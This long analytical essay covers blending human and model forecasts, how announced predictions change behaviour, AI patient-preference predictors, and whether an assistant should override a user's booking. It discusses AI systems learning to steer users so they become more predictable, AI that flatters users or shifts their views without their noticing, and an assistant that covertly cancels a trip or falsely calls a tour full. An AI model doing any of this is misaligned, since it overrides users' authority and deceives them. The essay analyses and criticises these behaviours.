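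Together, the jobseekers' and the random forest's forecasts accounted for 13.0% of the variation in who found work, compared with 8.4% for the random forest alone. So the jobseekers, despite their optimism, knew things that weren't in the official records. Adding the caseworkers' forecasts raised the share to 14.0%. The best simple rule was to predict success only when both the jobseeker and the random forest did, and it was right 66.2% of the time. That figure is probably slightly too high, because van den Berg and colleagues derived the rule from the same people they tested it on.

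### How much weight each forecast deserves

The gain from combining two forecasts depends on how large their errors are and how often they err in the same direction. Suppose a person and a model each forecast how happy the person will be after a move, on a scale from 0 to 100. Over many forecasts, each one's errors average zero. The person's errors have a standard deviation of 10, the model's have a standard deviation of 12, and the correlation between the two sets of errors is 0.2.

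The person is the better forecaster, so anyone who had to choose would ignore the model. A weighted average does better. Give the person's forecast a weight of w and the model's a weight of 1 − w. The error of the combined forecast is then the same weighted average of the two errors. Writing p and m for the two standard deviations and r for the correlation, its variance is:

V = w²p² + (1 − w)²m² + 2w(1 − w)rpm

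To find the weight that makes this as small as possible, take the derivative with respect to w and set it to zero:

2wp² − 2(1 − w)m² + 2(1 − 2w)rpm = 0

Solving for w gives:

w = (m² − rpm) ÷ (p² + m² − 2rpm)

Here rpm is 0.2 × 10 × 12 = 24, so the person's weight is w = (144 − 24) ÷ (100 + 144 − 48) = 120 ÷ 196, or about 0.61. The model's weight is the remaining 0.39. If the person predicts a happiness of 80 and the model predicts 60, the combined forecast is about 72.

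Putting the best weight back into the formula for V gives the smallest possible variance:

p²m²(1 − r²) ÷ (p² + m² − 2rpm) = 13,824 ÷ 196 ≈ 70.5

The combined forecast has an error of about 8.4, the square root of 70.5, which is lower than either forecaster's error alone. The weights don't have to be exact, since a plain average has an error of about 8.5.

Some correlation between the errors is unavoidable, because neither forecaster can foresee that a pipe will burst on the day of the survey. If the correlation reached 10 ÷ 12, or about 0.83, the best weight for the model would be zero, because a less accurate forecaster improves the combined forecast only if its errors are different enough from the other's.

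The best weights change a lot with the situation:

| Situation | Person's error | Model's error | Correlation | Weight on the person | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10 | 12 | 0.2 | 0.61 | 8.4 |
| Both rely on much the same information | 10 | 12 | 0.7 | 0.79 | 9.8 |
| New to the person, but common in the model's training data | 20 | 12 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 11.1 |
| Familiar to the person, but unlike anything in the training data | 10 | 30 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 9.9 |

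Having a first child might belong in the third row, because the parent has never done it before but millions of other people have written about doing it. A change in the user's family that only the user understands might belong in the last row.

Bias strengthens the case against picking a single winner. Suppose the person's forecasts run 8 points too high on average but are otherwise as before. Their typical error (the square root of the average squared error) rises from 10 to √(10² + 8²), or about 12.8, so the model wins with its error of 12. But subtracting 8 from each of the person's forecasts brings their error back to 10 and the error of the combined forecast back to 8.4. Without this correction, the best weighted combination has an error of 9.4, with a weight of 0.46 on the person.

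Such a correction can work, as it did for German jobseekers' forecasts. When van den Berg and colleagues raised the threshold for a prediction of success from 50% to 87%, to match the share who actually found work, the jobseekers' accuracy came close to the random forest's. Because of the impact bias, a correction to forecasts of feelings would have to lower those about good events and raise those about bad ones.

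Averaging can't remove a bias that both forecasters share. If the model has learned people's optimism from their own statements and also predicts 8 points too high, every weighted average will be 8 points too high, and the combined error rises to 11.6. Only a comparison with later reactions can reveal the shared bias.

The weights also have to come from such comparisons, which is a problem in new situations. Suppose an assistant has learned from a user's past that the best weights are 0.61 for the user's forecast and 0.39 for the model's, but in a new situation the model's error is 30 instead of 12. With the old weights, the combined error is about 14.2, while the user's own forecast has an error of 10. Weights learned from two years of restaurant visits may work very well for choosing the next restaurant, but they could make a forecast about emigrating worse than the user's own guess.

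## When being told a prediction changes the reaction

Comparing a person's forecast with a model's is straightforward only if neither forecast affects the reaction. A prediction kept secret from the person can't affect it, but people ask assistants for predictions because they want to hear them. Someone who hears "you'll regret this move within three months" may cancel the move, or make it and try to prove the assistant wrong.

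*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) begins with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. Later economists distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which can change them.

Making a prediction public can make it come true or make it fail. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. If a traffic app predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and it fills up. Some predictions are meant to prevent the event they predict, as when an alarm warns a driver of a collision.

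### Can an announced prediction be right?

Suppose a user has a 90% chance of going to the gym this week if nobody predicts anything. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) offers two simple formulas for how an announcement might change that. In one, the probability drifts towards the forecast:

new probability = α × forecast + (1 − α) × old probability

If α is 0.5, hearing a forecast of 50% lowers the user's chance of going from 90% to 70%.

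In the other formula, a confident forecast makes the outcome less certain, as when voters stay at home because they hear that their candidate is sure to win:

new probability = s × 0.5 + (1 − s) × old probability, where s = 4 × (forecast − 0.5)²

If the user hears the correct forecast that they have a 90% chance of going, their chance falls to about 64%, which makes the forecast inaccurate.

There is still a forecast that would come true if the user heard it. If they are told just under 78%, their chance of going also falls to just under 78%. In the 1950s Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that such a forecast always exists if small changes in the forecast never make the outcome jump. A forecast of 0% can't be above the outcome it produces and a forecast of 100% can't be below it, so the forecast and the outcome must be equal at some point in that range. The secret forecast of 90% and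 the announced forecast of 78% are both correct, because the first is for a user who hasn't heard a forecast and the second is for a user who has.

Matching the outcome in this way isn't enough to make a forecast useful. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasts can fit the outcomes they help to produce and still explain none of the variation in them. Suppose users were so suggestible that their chance of going always equalled the forecast they were given. Telling everyone 50% would be perfectly calibrated, since half of them would go, but it wouldn't help anyone guess which half. A forecast of 100% for everyone would always be right. Perdomo points out that an observer who saw only forecasts and outcomes might conclude that the forecaster had no influence and was just very good at predicting.

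### One box or two

Some people change their choices merely because they believe an AI has predicted them. *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,305 participants, based on a philosophical puzzle, Newcomb's paradox.

In the main version, participants could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A always contained $1. The researchers said that an AI had already predicted each person's choice, and that Box B contained $3 if the AI had predicted "only Box B" and nothing if it had predicted "both".

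| | Prediction: only Box B | Prediction: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Person takes only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Person takes both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Participants couldn't change what was in Box B, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more than taking Box B alone. But someone who thinks the AI has probably predicted their choice may expect to find the $3 only if they leave Box A. If the AI is right with probability p, people who take only Box B get 3p dollars on average, and people who take both get 1 + 3(1 − p). Taking only Box B therefore pays more on average when p is above two thirds.

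For comparison, other participants learned that a random device had determined the contents of Box B. In the first experiment, 41% of people took only Box B when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when a picker wheel had determined the box's contents. In the second, the figures were 45% and 15.3%. Letting people chat with the AI beforehand made no significant difference (42% took only Box B). Naito and Shirado combined the two experiments and found that about 43% of people gave up the dollar with the AI, compared with about 18% with the random device. The odds of giving it up were 3.39 times as high with the AI.

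The paper also reports that taking only Box B reduced participants' earnings by 10.7% to 42.9% compared with always taking both boxes, depending on whether Box B was full or empty. Since 18% gave up the dollar even with a random device, the AI itself cost people an average of about 25 cents each.

In the first experiment, the program always gave "only Box B" as its prediction, and participants didn't see it until they had chosen. No AI had predicted anything, and participants were reacting to the idea that a prediction existed, without knowing what it was.

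It is less clear why they reacted. In the second experiment, people thought on average that the AI would match their choice about 62 or 63 times in 100, below the two thirds needed to justify taking one box. Those who took one box didn't rate the AI as significantly more accurate than those who took both. Naito and Shirado suggest that people come to see the prediction and their own choice as tied together, which they call "predictive binding". But some participants said they guessed that the AI expected them to play safe and did the opposite, so the same choice can come from going along with a prediction or from defying it.

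The effect also occurs when the predictor is a human expert. In a third experiment, 303 people read about situations such as an employer that has already decided whether to make them an offer, based on a prediction of whether they will interview elsewhere. People made the choice equivalent to taking one box, such as turning down the other interview, in 10.6% of cases without a prediction, 26.7% with an AI's prediction and 36.6% with a human expert's.

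### Accuracy that rises without learning

In the last experiment, 201 people made the choice five times, and after each round they saw the prediction and what they had won. For about half of them, the AI predicted "both boxes" every time. Its accuracy rose from 48.5% in the first round to 69.3% in the fifth because more participants chose both boxes.

Naito and Shirado describe this as self-fulfilling, and in a sense it was, since the prediction emptied Box B. But people may have been responding to the payouts, because taking only Box B paid nothing in every round, while taking both paid $1. For the other participants, the AI always predicted "only Box B", and the share who took only that box stayed about the same. If being told a prediction made people more likely to follow it, accuracy should have risen there too, unless the extra dollar for taking both boxes offset the effect. Nobody played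 five rounds with a random device, so the experiment can't separate the influence of the prediction from that of the payouts.

In the final round, about 31% of people still took only Box B after the AI had repeatedly predicted that they would take both boxes. That is about twice the 15.3% who took only Box B with a random device, but the random-device group was in a different experiment and chose only once.

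Whatever the cause, anyone who saw only the accuracy figures would think the AI was learning more about its users. Predictions can change payoffs outside the laboratory too. A lender that expects a customer to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely.

### Showing people a prediction of their own choice

In *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) showed some people real predictions of their choices before they chose. Each of 754 participants decided how much of 200 points, worth £2, to give to a stranger. A statistical model used demographics such as age, gender and income to predict whether each person would give at most a quarter, between a quarter and a half, or more than half. The researchers generated a prediction for every participant but showed it to only some of them.

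People who saw no prediction gave away 35.8% of their points on average, and people who saw one gave away 31.5%. Yet the predictions were not significantly less accurate when people saw them, because much of the change happened within the predicted ranges. Someone who saw "between 51 and 100 points" could give 60 instead of 100, and the prediction would still be correct.

The content of the prediction may not have mattered much. Some participants learned that a human expert had found the tool unhelpful and decided not to show them its prediction. They gave about 29%, so withholding the prediction lowered generosity at least as much as showing it. Gorny and colleagues suggest that participants were responding to what they saw as unkind treatment.

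People with high reactance, a tendency to resist threats to their freedom, showed some sign of defiance. When those who scored above the median on a reactance questionnaire saw a prediction, they fell below the predicted range by an average of 3.6 percentage points more than similar people who saw none. People with lower scores showed no significant effect. The analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

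The predictions were crude. In testing, the tool was right 61.7% of the time. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so the researchers truthfully told participants that the tool was 85.1% more accurate than random guessing. But about 70% of the decisions in its data fell in the middle range, so always predicting that range would have been right more often. Gorny and colleagues expect more accurate and more precise predictions to have larger effects.

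### Meeting a future self

Some simulations influence people by suggesting a new option. Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, asked 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 about a real decision they faced, such as whether to become a doctor or an engineer. Most of them then talked for at least seven minutes with one or more animated portraits of themselves, aged by 30 years and speaking in a copy of their voice. Each portrait described a life that had followed from one of the options. A control group thought the decision over as they usually would.

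Among people who met a future self for each of their two options, 34.2% switched from one to the other, compared with 10.8% of the control group. Meeting only one future self seemed to draw people towards that life, but the effects fell just short of statistical significance. Other participants also met a future self who had taken a path they hadn't mentioned, such as becoming a professor of bioengineering. Of these, 20% came to prefer the new path, while 2.7% of the control group moved to a third option.

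No one suggested a third option to the control group, so suggesting one in a single sentence might have worked nearly as well as the talking portrait. The researchers also asked only what people preferred right after the conversation and didn't check what they later did. The portraits were meant as simulations, not forecasts, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues instructed the language model to show how each choice could turn out well. A user who took one as a prediction would therefore get an account slanted toward good outcomes.

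### Sealing the prediction

If hearing a prediction can change how people react, a test of accuracy has to separate how accurate the prediction is from how it affects the people who hear it. In the three-part test from the previous section, researchers should record and seal the model's forecast before anything else happens. They can then choose at random who sees it.

Suppose a model predicts whether each of 200 people will finish an online course, and researchers show the predictions to only half of them. If 60 of the 100 hidden predictions come true and 75 of the 100 disclosed ones do, the model's accuracy is 60%. Apart from chance differences between the groups, the extra 15 points are the effect of seeing the prediction. Reporting the 67.5% average would combine that effect with the model's accuracy.

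The experiment by Gorny and colleagues shows that equal accuracy in both groups wouldn't prove that the predictions had no influence. Researchers should also compare what people in each group did, such as how much of the course they completed.

Knowing that a prediction exists may change people's reactions even if they don't see it. The participants who gave up a dollar had not seen a prediction when they chose. A careful study would therefore include people who hear nothing about predictions until after they have reacted. A company with an assistant already in use could do something similar by withholding a random tenth of the assistant's predictions and measuring accuracy only on those.

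### Better predictions or more predictable people

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways for a system to become more accurate. It can learn, which means getting better at predicting people as they are, or it can steer, which means changing people so that its predictions fit them better.

If a system is trained to predict accurately and its recommendations affect what people watch later, training can favour recommendations that narrow their taste, even if no one intends it. For example, a service might correctly predict what someone who watches many kinds of film will choose 60% of the time. If it keeps recommending crime dramas until they watch one nine nights out of ten, it can predict "crime drama" every night and be right 90% of the time.

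Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that rewarding approval creates the same problem, because a system can raise its ratings by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. They tested the idea about accuracy in simulations. In the simplest, a program had to predict two random numbers, and the best guess for both was zero. But a wrong guess above 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable from then on, and so easier to predict. The program didn't learn to make this wrong guess under ordinary training, but it often did when the researchers added a second layer of training that repeatedly copied its best-scoring versions. In a simulated news service, the second layer also made users' interests shift faster and further.

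Krueger and colleagues built these simulations so that predictions or recommendations would change what came next. The results show that programs can learn to use such an effect during training, but not how large the effect is in people. The researchers proposed moving programs between separate copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

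The incentive also depends on how a company trains its system. A model trained to predict survey answers that people have already given can't become more accurate by influencing those people. The risk arises when a system keeps learning from people who respond to its output, as recommendation systems often do. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) says that the clicks and views these systems learn from reflect quick, emotional reactions more than considered ones. A service could therefore become better at predicting what its users click on while drawing them away from what they would choose on reflection.

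The experiments with people support only part of this worry. A prediction, or just the belief that one exists, can change choices involving a few dollars, and simulated futures can change what people say about bigger decisions. But the experiments provide little evidence that predictions make people more predictable. Gorny and colleagues did not find that people moved their choices towards the predicted range, and the AI in the box experiment became more accurate only when the payouts also encouraged people to make the predicted choice. None of these systems learned from its effect on people, so none could have learned to steer them.

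If a system steered its users, their ratings of it might not show this. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants ranked a set of options and then discussed them with an AI. When the AI personalised its approach, participants reconsidered their rankings more often and moved them closer to the AI's, but their opinions of the AI did not detectably change. The study also cites work by Cheng and others in which people trusted and preferred AI systems that flattered them, even when the advice made them less inclined to act constructively.

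Sealed predictions would reveal only the steering that happens when someone hears a particular prediction. If two years of recommendations have narrowed a person's tastes, even a sealed prediction of that person's reactions will be more accurate than it would have been before. To detect that effect, researchers would have to compare long-term users with similar people randomly assigned not to use the system.

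## Predicting the wishes of patients who cannot speak

A patient in a coma can't hear a prediction of their wishes, so it can't change those wishes, but they also can't correct it if it's wrong. Someone else has to decide how to treat them, and since 2007 researchers have proposed using statistical predictions to help.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a married woman of 26 who suffered a severe brain injury when her heart stopped. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on a feeding tube. She had no advance directive, a document stating how a person wants doctors to treat them if they lose the ability to decide. Her husband and parents disagreed strongly about what she would have wanted.

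When patients cannot speak for themselves, a surrogate, usually a close relative, decides for them. In many countries surrogates are supposed to use substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have decided. If nobody knows enough about the patient's values to do that, the surrogate chooses what is in the patient's best interests. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide when key decisions come up.

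### How often families are right

Because a patient in a coma can't confirm a surrogate's prediction, researchers test surrogates of people who can still make their own decisions. They ask each person to imagine a situation, such as a coma after a major stroke, and say whether they would want doctors to restart their heart. Separately, they ask the person's surrogate to predict the answer.

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted patients' wishes correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than relatives the law would appoint, and several studies found that doctors were less accurate. Discussing treatment wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy either, although *Advance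 Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed them were more accurate.

Earp and colleagues write that surrogates' accuracy seems to hover around chance. That is too harsh if chance means a coin toss, which would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question. But surrogates did no better than a rule that ignores the individual. Shalowitz and colleagues based their rule on surveys of Americans. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and that otherwise they don't. In the scenarios where the researchers could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. (Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.)

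So knowing the patient gave relatives no overall advantage over a crude rule. Relatives may still know something useful, since they and the rule may have been right about different patients. If so, combining their predictions could work better than using either alone, as it did with the predictions of German jobseekers and an algorithm.

### From similar patients to one patient's own words

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea of a rule into a proposal for a Patient Preference Predictor. A large survey would record people's age, religion, education and other characteristics, along with the treatments they would want in various situations. A program would use the correlations to estimate what a new patient would want. According to Funer and Hempeler, Rid and Wendler considered three roles for the predictor. Its estimate could inform the discussion, serve as a weak default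 that applies unless the surrogate objects, or serve as a strong default that gives way only to compelling evidence that it contradicts the patient's values.

This kind of predictor would treat S as a typical woman of her age and background, so it would be wrong about her if she wasn't typical. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a personalised version. Developers would fine-tune a language model on a patient's emails, social media posts, medical records, past treatment decisions and any questionnaire answers. They could give medical records more influence than shopping history by repeating them more often during training. The model might predict that S would want to continue tube feeding even if most similar women would not.

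The model would also predict how certain S would be and how she would want others to make the decision, including how much say her family should have. How they make it could matter as much as the treatment itself, since some patients would accept a less accurate decision if their family made it.

### What the tests measured

By April 2026, Earp and colleagues were still working on a full prototype. Other researchers have tested parts of the idea.

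| Predictor | Whose choices | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical models trained on a survey | 1,811 Swiss adults | up to 70.6% |
| GPT-4, shown 28 earlier choices | 50 synthetic cancer patients | 70.5% |
| GPT-4, shown 5 earlier choices | 605 synthetic kidney patients | 80.0% |
| System trained through dilemmas | 12 patient-surrogate pairs | 81.7% |

Starke, Jox and colleagues report the Swiss result in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used three models, none of them a language model, to predict whether people would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One used only demographics, another used information that medical records are likely to contain, and the third used richer information about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the people's partners.

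The cancer study, *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, used a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between two options that differ in several ways. Researchers then work out from the choices how much each feature matters. Patients chose between treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 was given 28 of each patient's choices and predicted another 20. In a separate experiment, it was right only 53% of the time when given five choices and 64% when given ten.

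But the patients were synthetic. Cheng and colleagues generated the patients' choices from the answers of real people who had had cancer, and later described such data as homogeneous. GPT-4 could therefore predict the choices well by working out what these patients had in common, without learning how they differed.

Their follow-up, *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, gave synthetic patients varied preferences and had them choose between donor kidneys. GPT-4 was right 75.5% of the time when given one earlier choice and 80.0% when given five, so it needed very little information about the individual to reach most of its accuracy. The kidney choices may have been easier to predict than the cancer treatments.

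The highest figure in the table comes from a 2026 test with only 12 pairs. Replacing one person whom the system always predicted correctly with one it predicted correctly half the time would lower the average by about four points. The result justifies a larger test, but it doesn't show that the system generally predicts better than families do. The same caution applies to the 86.7% agreement with participants that NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports for an early prototype at the National University of Singapore.

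Proponents sometimes hope for more than the evidence supports. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) cite the 85% accuracy of Park and colleagues' digital twins and say that a similar result for treatment choices would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85% is normalised accuracy. The raw figure in the later analysis was 65.6%, slightly below the surrogates' 68%, though these two figures aren't directly comparable either, because the twins answered survey questions with more options than the surrogates had.

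### A forecast of a forecast

In all these tests, the correct answer is what a capable person, real or simulated, chooses in a hypothetical situation. When real people say what they would want in a coma, they are predicting their own wishes, so a model that matched their answers perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes.

Some of those mistakes are about medical facts. *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences* analysed the answers of 1,469 older Swiss adults from the same long-running survey that Starke and colleagues used. People who overestimated how many patients survive resuscitation were more likely to want it. If someone wants resuscitation only because they think it usually works, a correct prediction of their answer may be a poor guide to what they would choose if they knew the odds.

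People may also misjudge life with an illness. The students who imagined having kidney disease expected to be less happy than actual patients were. In *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) point out that training and testing a predictor on people's forecasts of their own preferences risks circularity if those forecasts are unreliable. They suggest starting with events such as exam results, where researchers can later observe the reaction.

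Even an accurate prediction can become outdated, because patients' wishes can change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' wishes about end-of-life care stayed stable, but roughly 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors on people who are close to losing capacity, and asking them again if they recover. This would shorten the time between the stated wish and the real situation, but it wouldn't remove the problem, because a serious illness can change what someone wants.

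### Is a predicted wish a choice?

Some critics would object to a predictor even if it were always right. Funer and Hempeler draw on the philosophers Buchanan and Brock, who argued that writing an advance directive is itself a choice, as well as evidence of what someone would choose. If a patient's emails suggest that she would refuse a ventilator, she still hasn't refused one, just as a couple everyone correctly expects to marry aren't married until the wedding.

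Earp and colleagues accept that respecting someone's autonomy involves more than giving them what they prefer. They would use a predictor only when the patient's stated wishes don't settle the matter. The alternative then is usually a relative's guess, which isn't the patient's choice either. So the objection is a good reason to put directives ahead of predictions, but not to ignore predictions when there is no directive.

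Funer and Hempeler don't rule out predictors, but they want at least as much effort to go into helping people state their wishes in advance. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of such efforts have had limited success. They also cite a review that found no evidence that advance planning made care more likely to match patients' goals.

Ballantyne and Style, two commentators on the original proposal, suggested combining the approaches by having a model draft a directive while the person can still read, correct and approve it. The directive would then record the person's own choice instead of a prediction. This would work less well if people approved the draft without much thought, or if reading it changed what they wanted.

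### The right answer for the wrong reasons

Suppose a predictor uses a man's education to predict that he would refuse a ventilator, since most people with the same education would. The prediction is correct, but he would have refused because of what he saw when his brother was on one. He might be appalled that his education played any part in the decision to let him die. The philosophers Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin raised objections of this kind to predictors based on similar patients.

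A model trained on the man's own writing might pick up what he said about his brother. But Starke and Jox, who later helped build the Swiss predictor, argued that even a personalised language model wouldn't understand his reasoning in the way respect for his autonomy requires.

Earp and colleagues reply that this holds models to a higher standard than families. If the man's sister remembers him saying that he would refuse a ventilator, doctors will take that seriously even if she has no idea why he said it. This reply is fair when a model's prediction is based on something the patient said, but weaker when it is inferred from unrelated facts, because the sister is reporting what he said and the model's answer is a guess.

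Patients may also care how others find out what they want. Someone might mind a stranger's program searching their private messages more than getting the wrong treatment. Earp and colleagues would let people decline the tool or exclude particular sources. But that protects only people who have thought about it in advance, and many of them could have written an advance directive. For patients who never gave permission, Earp and colleagues list several options, from asking the family to not using the tool, but don't choose between them.

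Patients and surrogates may want different things from a predictor. Earp and colleagues cite research in which only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after learning that surrogates often don't know patients' wishes. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Some surrogates also worried that hospitals might use predictions to deny patients expensive care.

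### Unhelpful or unnecessary?

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that personalised predictors fail whether or not a patient's data contains relevant evidence. Her example is Alice, who is unconscious with brain damage after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived.

Suppose a month earlier Alice had written to a close friend that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and dependent on a machine. Her family should read that message themselves, to see when she wrote it and judge whether she was serious. A model trained on it might give the right answer, but the family couldn't tell where the answer came from. If Alice had never written anything relevant, the model would still answer from patterns in other people's writing, and her family might mistake that answer for her view.

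In the most realistic case, the evidence about a patient's wishes conflicts. Alice might have spent years repeating her church's teaching that withdrawing life support is a sin, then told a friend she doubted it but hid this from her family. Marchegiani expects a fine-tuned model to repeat the older view because it appears more often in its training data.

She instead proposes a search tool that would find relevant passages in the patient's messages and quote them with their dates and sources, leaving the family and doctors to interpret them. The drawback is the loss of privacy, since a search for Alice's views on life support might also reveal an affair.

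Marchegiani's argument works well against a model that gives a single answer without any evidence. But evidence is often useful without being decisive. Alice may never have mentioned life support but written dozens of messages about pain, independence and her children. Together, these messages might make one answer more likely, even if no single message settles the question. Park and colleagues' digital twins provide some support for this, since interviews helped even with questions that the interviews didn't clearly answer.

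Such a prediction still depends on which attitudes tend to occur together in other people, as Marchegiani could point out. But relatives reason in much the same way when they conclude that someone so independent would hate to live on a ventilator.

A tool could also do both jobs, first showing the family the relevant passages and then giving an estimate. Earp and colleagues imagine a model that points to an email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate. The email may not be the source of the prediction, because no one can reliably trace a model's answer back to particular training data. But the family can check that he wrote it and decide how much it matters.

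### When the patient can still decide

Proponents don't suggest using these tools to overrule patients who can decide for themselves. Substituted judgment means working out what a patient would decide if she were able to. If a capable patient has just refused an operation, her decision is already known, and a model that predicts she would accept it is wrong.

Wilkinson and colleagues describe the standard view that capable adults have a "right to be wrong", so doctors should respect a refusal even if they know for certain that the patient will regret it. Some ethicists disagree. *Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices* proposes giving capable adults simulations of how their lives might unfold, to consider when making their own decisions.

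Earp and colleagues say a predictor should identify the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, even if she would have chosen differently. For example, if a patient always refused injections because of an extreme fear of needles, doctors shouldn't withhold intravenous drugs once she is unconscious. This is sensible for a phobia, but someone has to decide which of a patient's wishes reflect her deeper values. This aim also makes the predictor harder to test, since a prediction that differs from the patient's stated choice might be an error or what the designers intended.

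The hardest cases involve patients who have lost some of their capacity but can still express a wish. Suppose a man wrote a directive refusing antibiotics if he had advanced dementia. He now has advanced dementia and pneumonia, seems to enjoy his days, and asks for medicine. If he still understands the decision, he can change his mind, and the directive no longer applies. If he doesn't, substituted judgment favours the directive, because he wrote it for this situation while he could still decide, but his best interests may favour the antibiotics.

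Earp and colleagues say that an incapacitated patient's present attitudes may be clues to their earlier wishes and may also deserve weight in their own right. They don't say how much weight. Wilkinson and colleagues, discussing children with partial capacity, note that overriding a wish can cause distress and may require restraint. The same would apply to an adult with dementia who kept pulling out a drip he had requested in his advance directive.

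A predictor can't settle this conflict. If developers train it on what the man wrote before his illness, its prediction will probably match the directive, but that isn't independent evidence because both reflect his earlier views. If they train it on what he has said since, its prediction will probably match his present wish. Choosing the training data therefore means deciding whether his earlier or present wishes should prevail. He could have settled the matter himself by writing in the directive what should happen if he later seemed to disagree with it.

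## Whether a prediction should override what the user says

An assistant overrides a user when it acts on a prediction about them against what they have said. Most users can speak for themselves, so they can tell the assistant that its prediction is wrong. Assistants had little to override when they only wrote text, but one that can book flights and spend money could also stop a purchase because it predicts that the user will regret it.

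Suppose a user asks her assistant to book a non-refundable $3,000 week of trekking in Patagonia. "I'll love it," she writes. "I really want to go." The assistant has two years of her messages, including complaints about every cold or wet holiday she took, and it estimates a 60% chance that she will regret the trip.

### A forecast, a preference and an instruction

When a user says "I'll love it," she is predicting her own reaction, and she may be wrong. No published study has shown that a language model would predict her reaction better than she can, but suppose this model does.

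"I really want to go" expresses a preference, which may not depend on the forecast. Perhaps she promised her sister they would go, and would still want to if she knew it would rain all week. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes preferences as layered, with short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values that can conflict. A prediction that she will be cold and tired mainly concerns her short-term wants.

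When the user says "Book it," she is giving an instruction, which may be unwise but can't be false. She has the authority to give it because the money and the week are hers. Her accountant may predict much better than she can which purchases she will regret, but that doesn't entitle the accountant to cancel them.

So even strong evidence that she won't love the trip doesn't show that she doesn't want to go, much less that the assistant may refuse to let her. The key question is whether she would still want to go if she believed the prediction, and she is the best person to ask. "Regret" is also ambiguous, because she might regret the cost and still be glad she went with her sister.

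### What the assistant could do

The assistant has at least six options.

| Response | If she would have regretted going | If she would have been glad she went |
|---|---|---|
| Comply without comment | She loses $3,000 and a week | She goes |
| Tell her the prediction, then do as she says | She may reconsider | She spends a minute reading it |
| Ask what the prediction leaves out | She may reconsider | She explains about her sister |
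| Offer a reversible choice | She can cancel if she changes her mind in time | She may pay a little more |
| Decline openly | She may drop the idea or book it herself | She has to book it herself |
| Act against her | She keeps her money | She loses the trip, perhaps without knowing why |

Telling her the prediction takes little effort, but it could affect how she experiences the trip, since someone who expects to be miserable may notice every discomfort. Reminding her what she wrote about the rain in Norway would probably help more than announcing a 60% chance of regret, because she can judge whether Norway is a fair comparison but can't check where the 60% came from.

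Asking makes sense when she probably knows something the assistant doesn't, as with the promise to her sister. Asking about every purchase would be a nuisance.

A reversible choice might be a refundable version of the same trip for $300 more. Financially, this is worth it if she has more than a 10% chance of canceling in time, because 10% of $3,000 is $300. But it won't help if she changes her mind during the trip because it keeps raining.

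In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine that always does what people ask isn't useful and may be unsafe. They add that machines are sometimes wrong, so people should sometimes reject a machine's refusal. If the assistant openly declines to book the trip, most users can book it themselves in ten minutes. But for a blind user who can't use the tour company's website without the assistant, declining might be almost the same as a veto.

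The assistant could act against her by cancelling the booking, letting the offer expire or telling her that the tour is full. Each of these would take the decision away from her, and the last two would also hide that the assistant made it.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple mathematical model to work out when a machine has reason to let a person stop it. In the model, a robot is considering an action but isn't sure how much it would benefit the human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow or stop it. Its only goal is the best outcome for the human.

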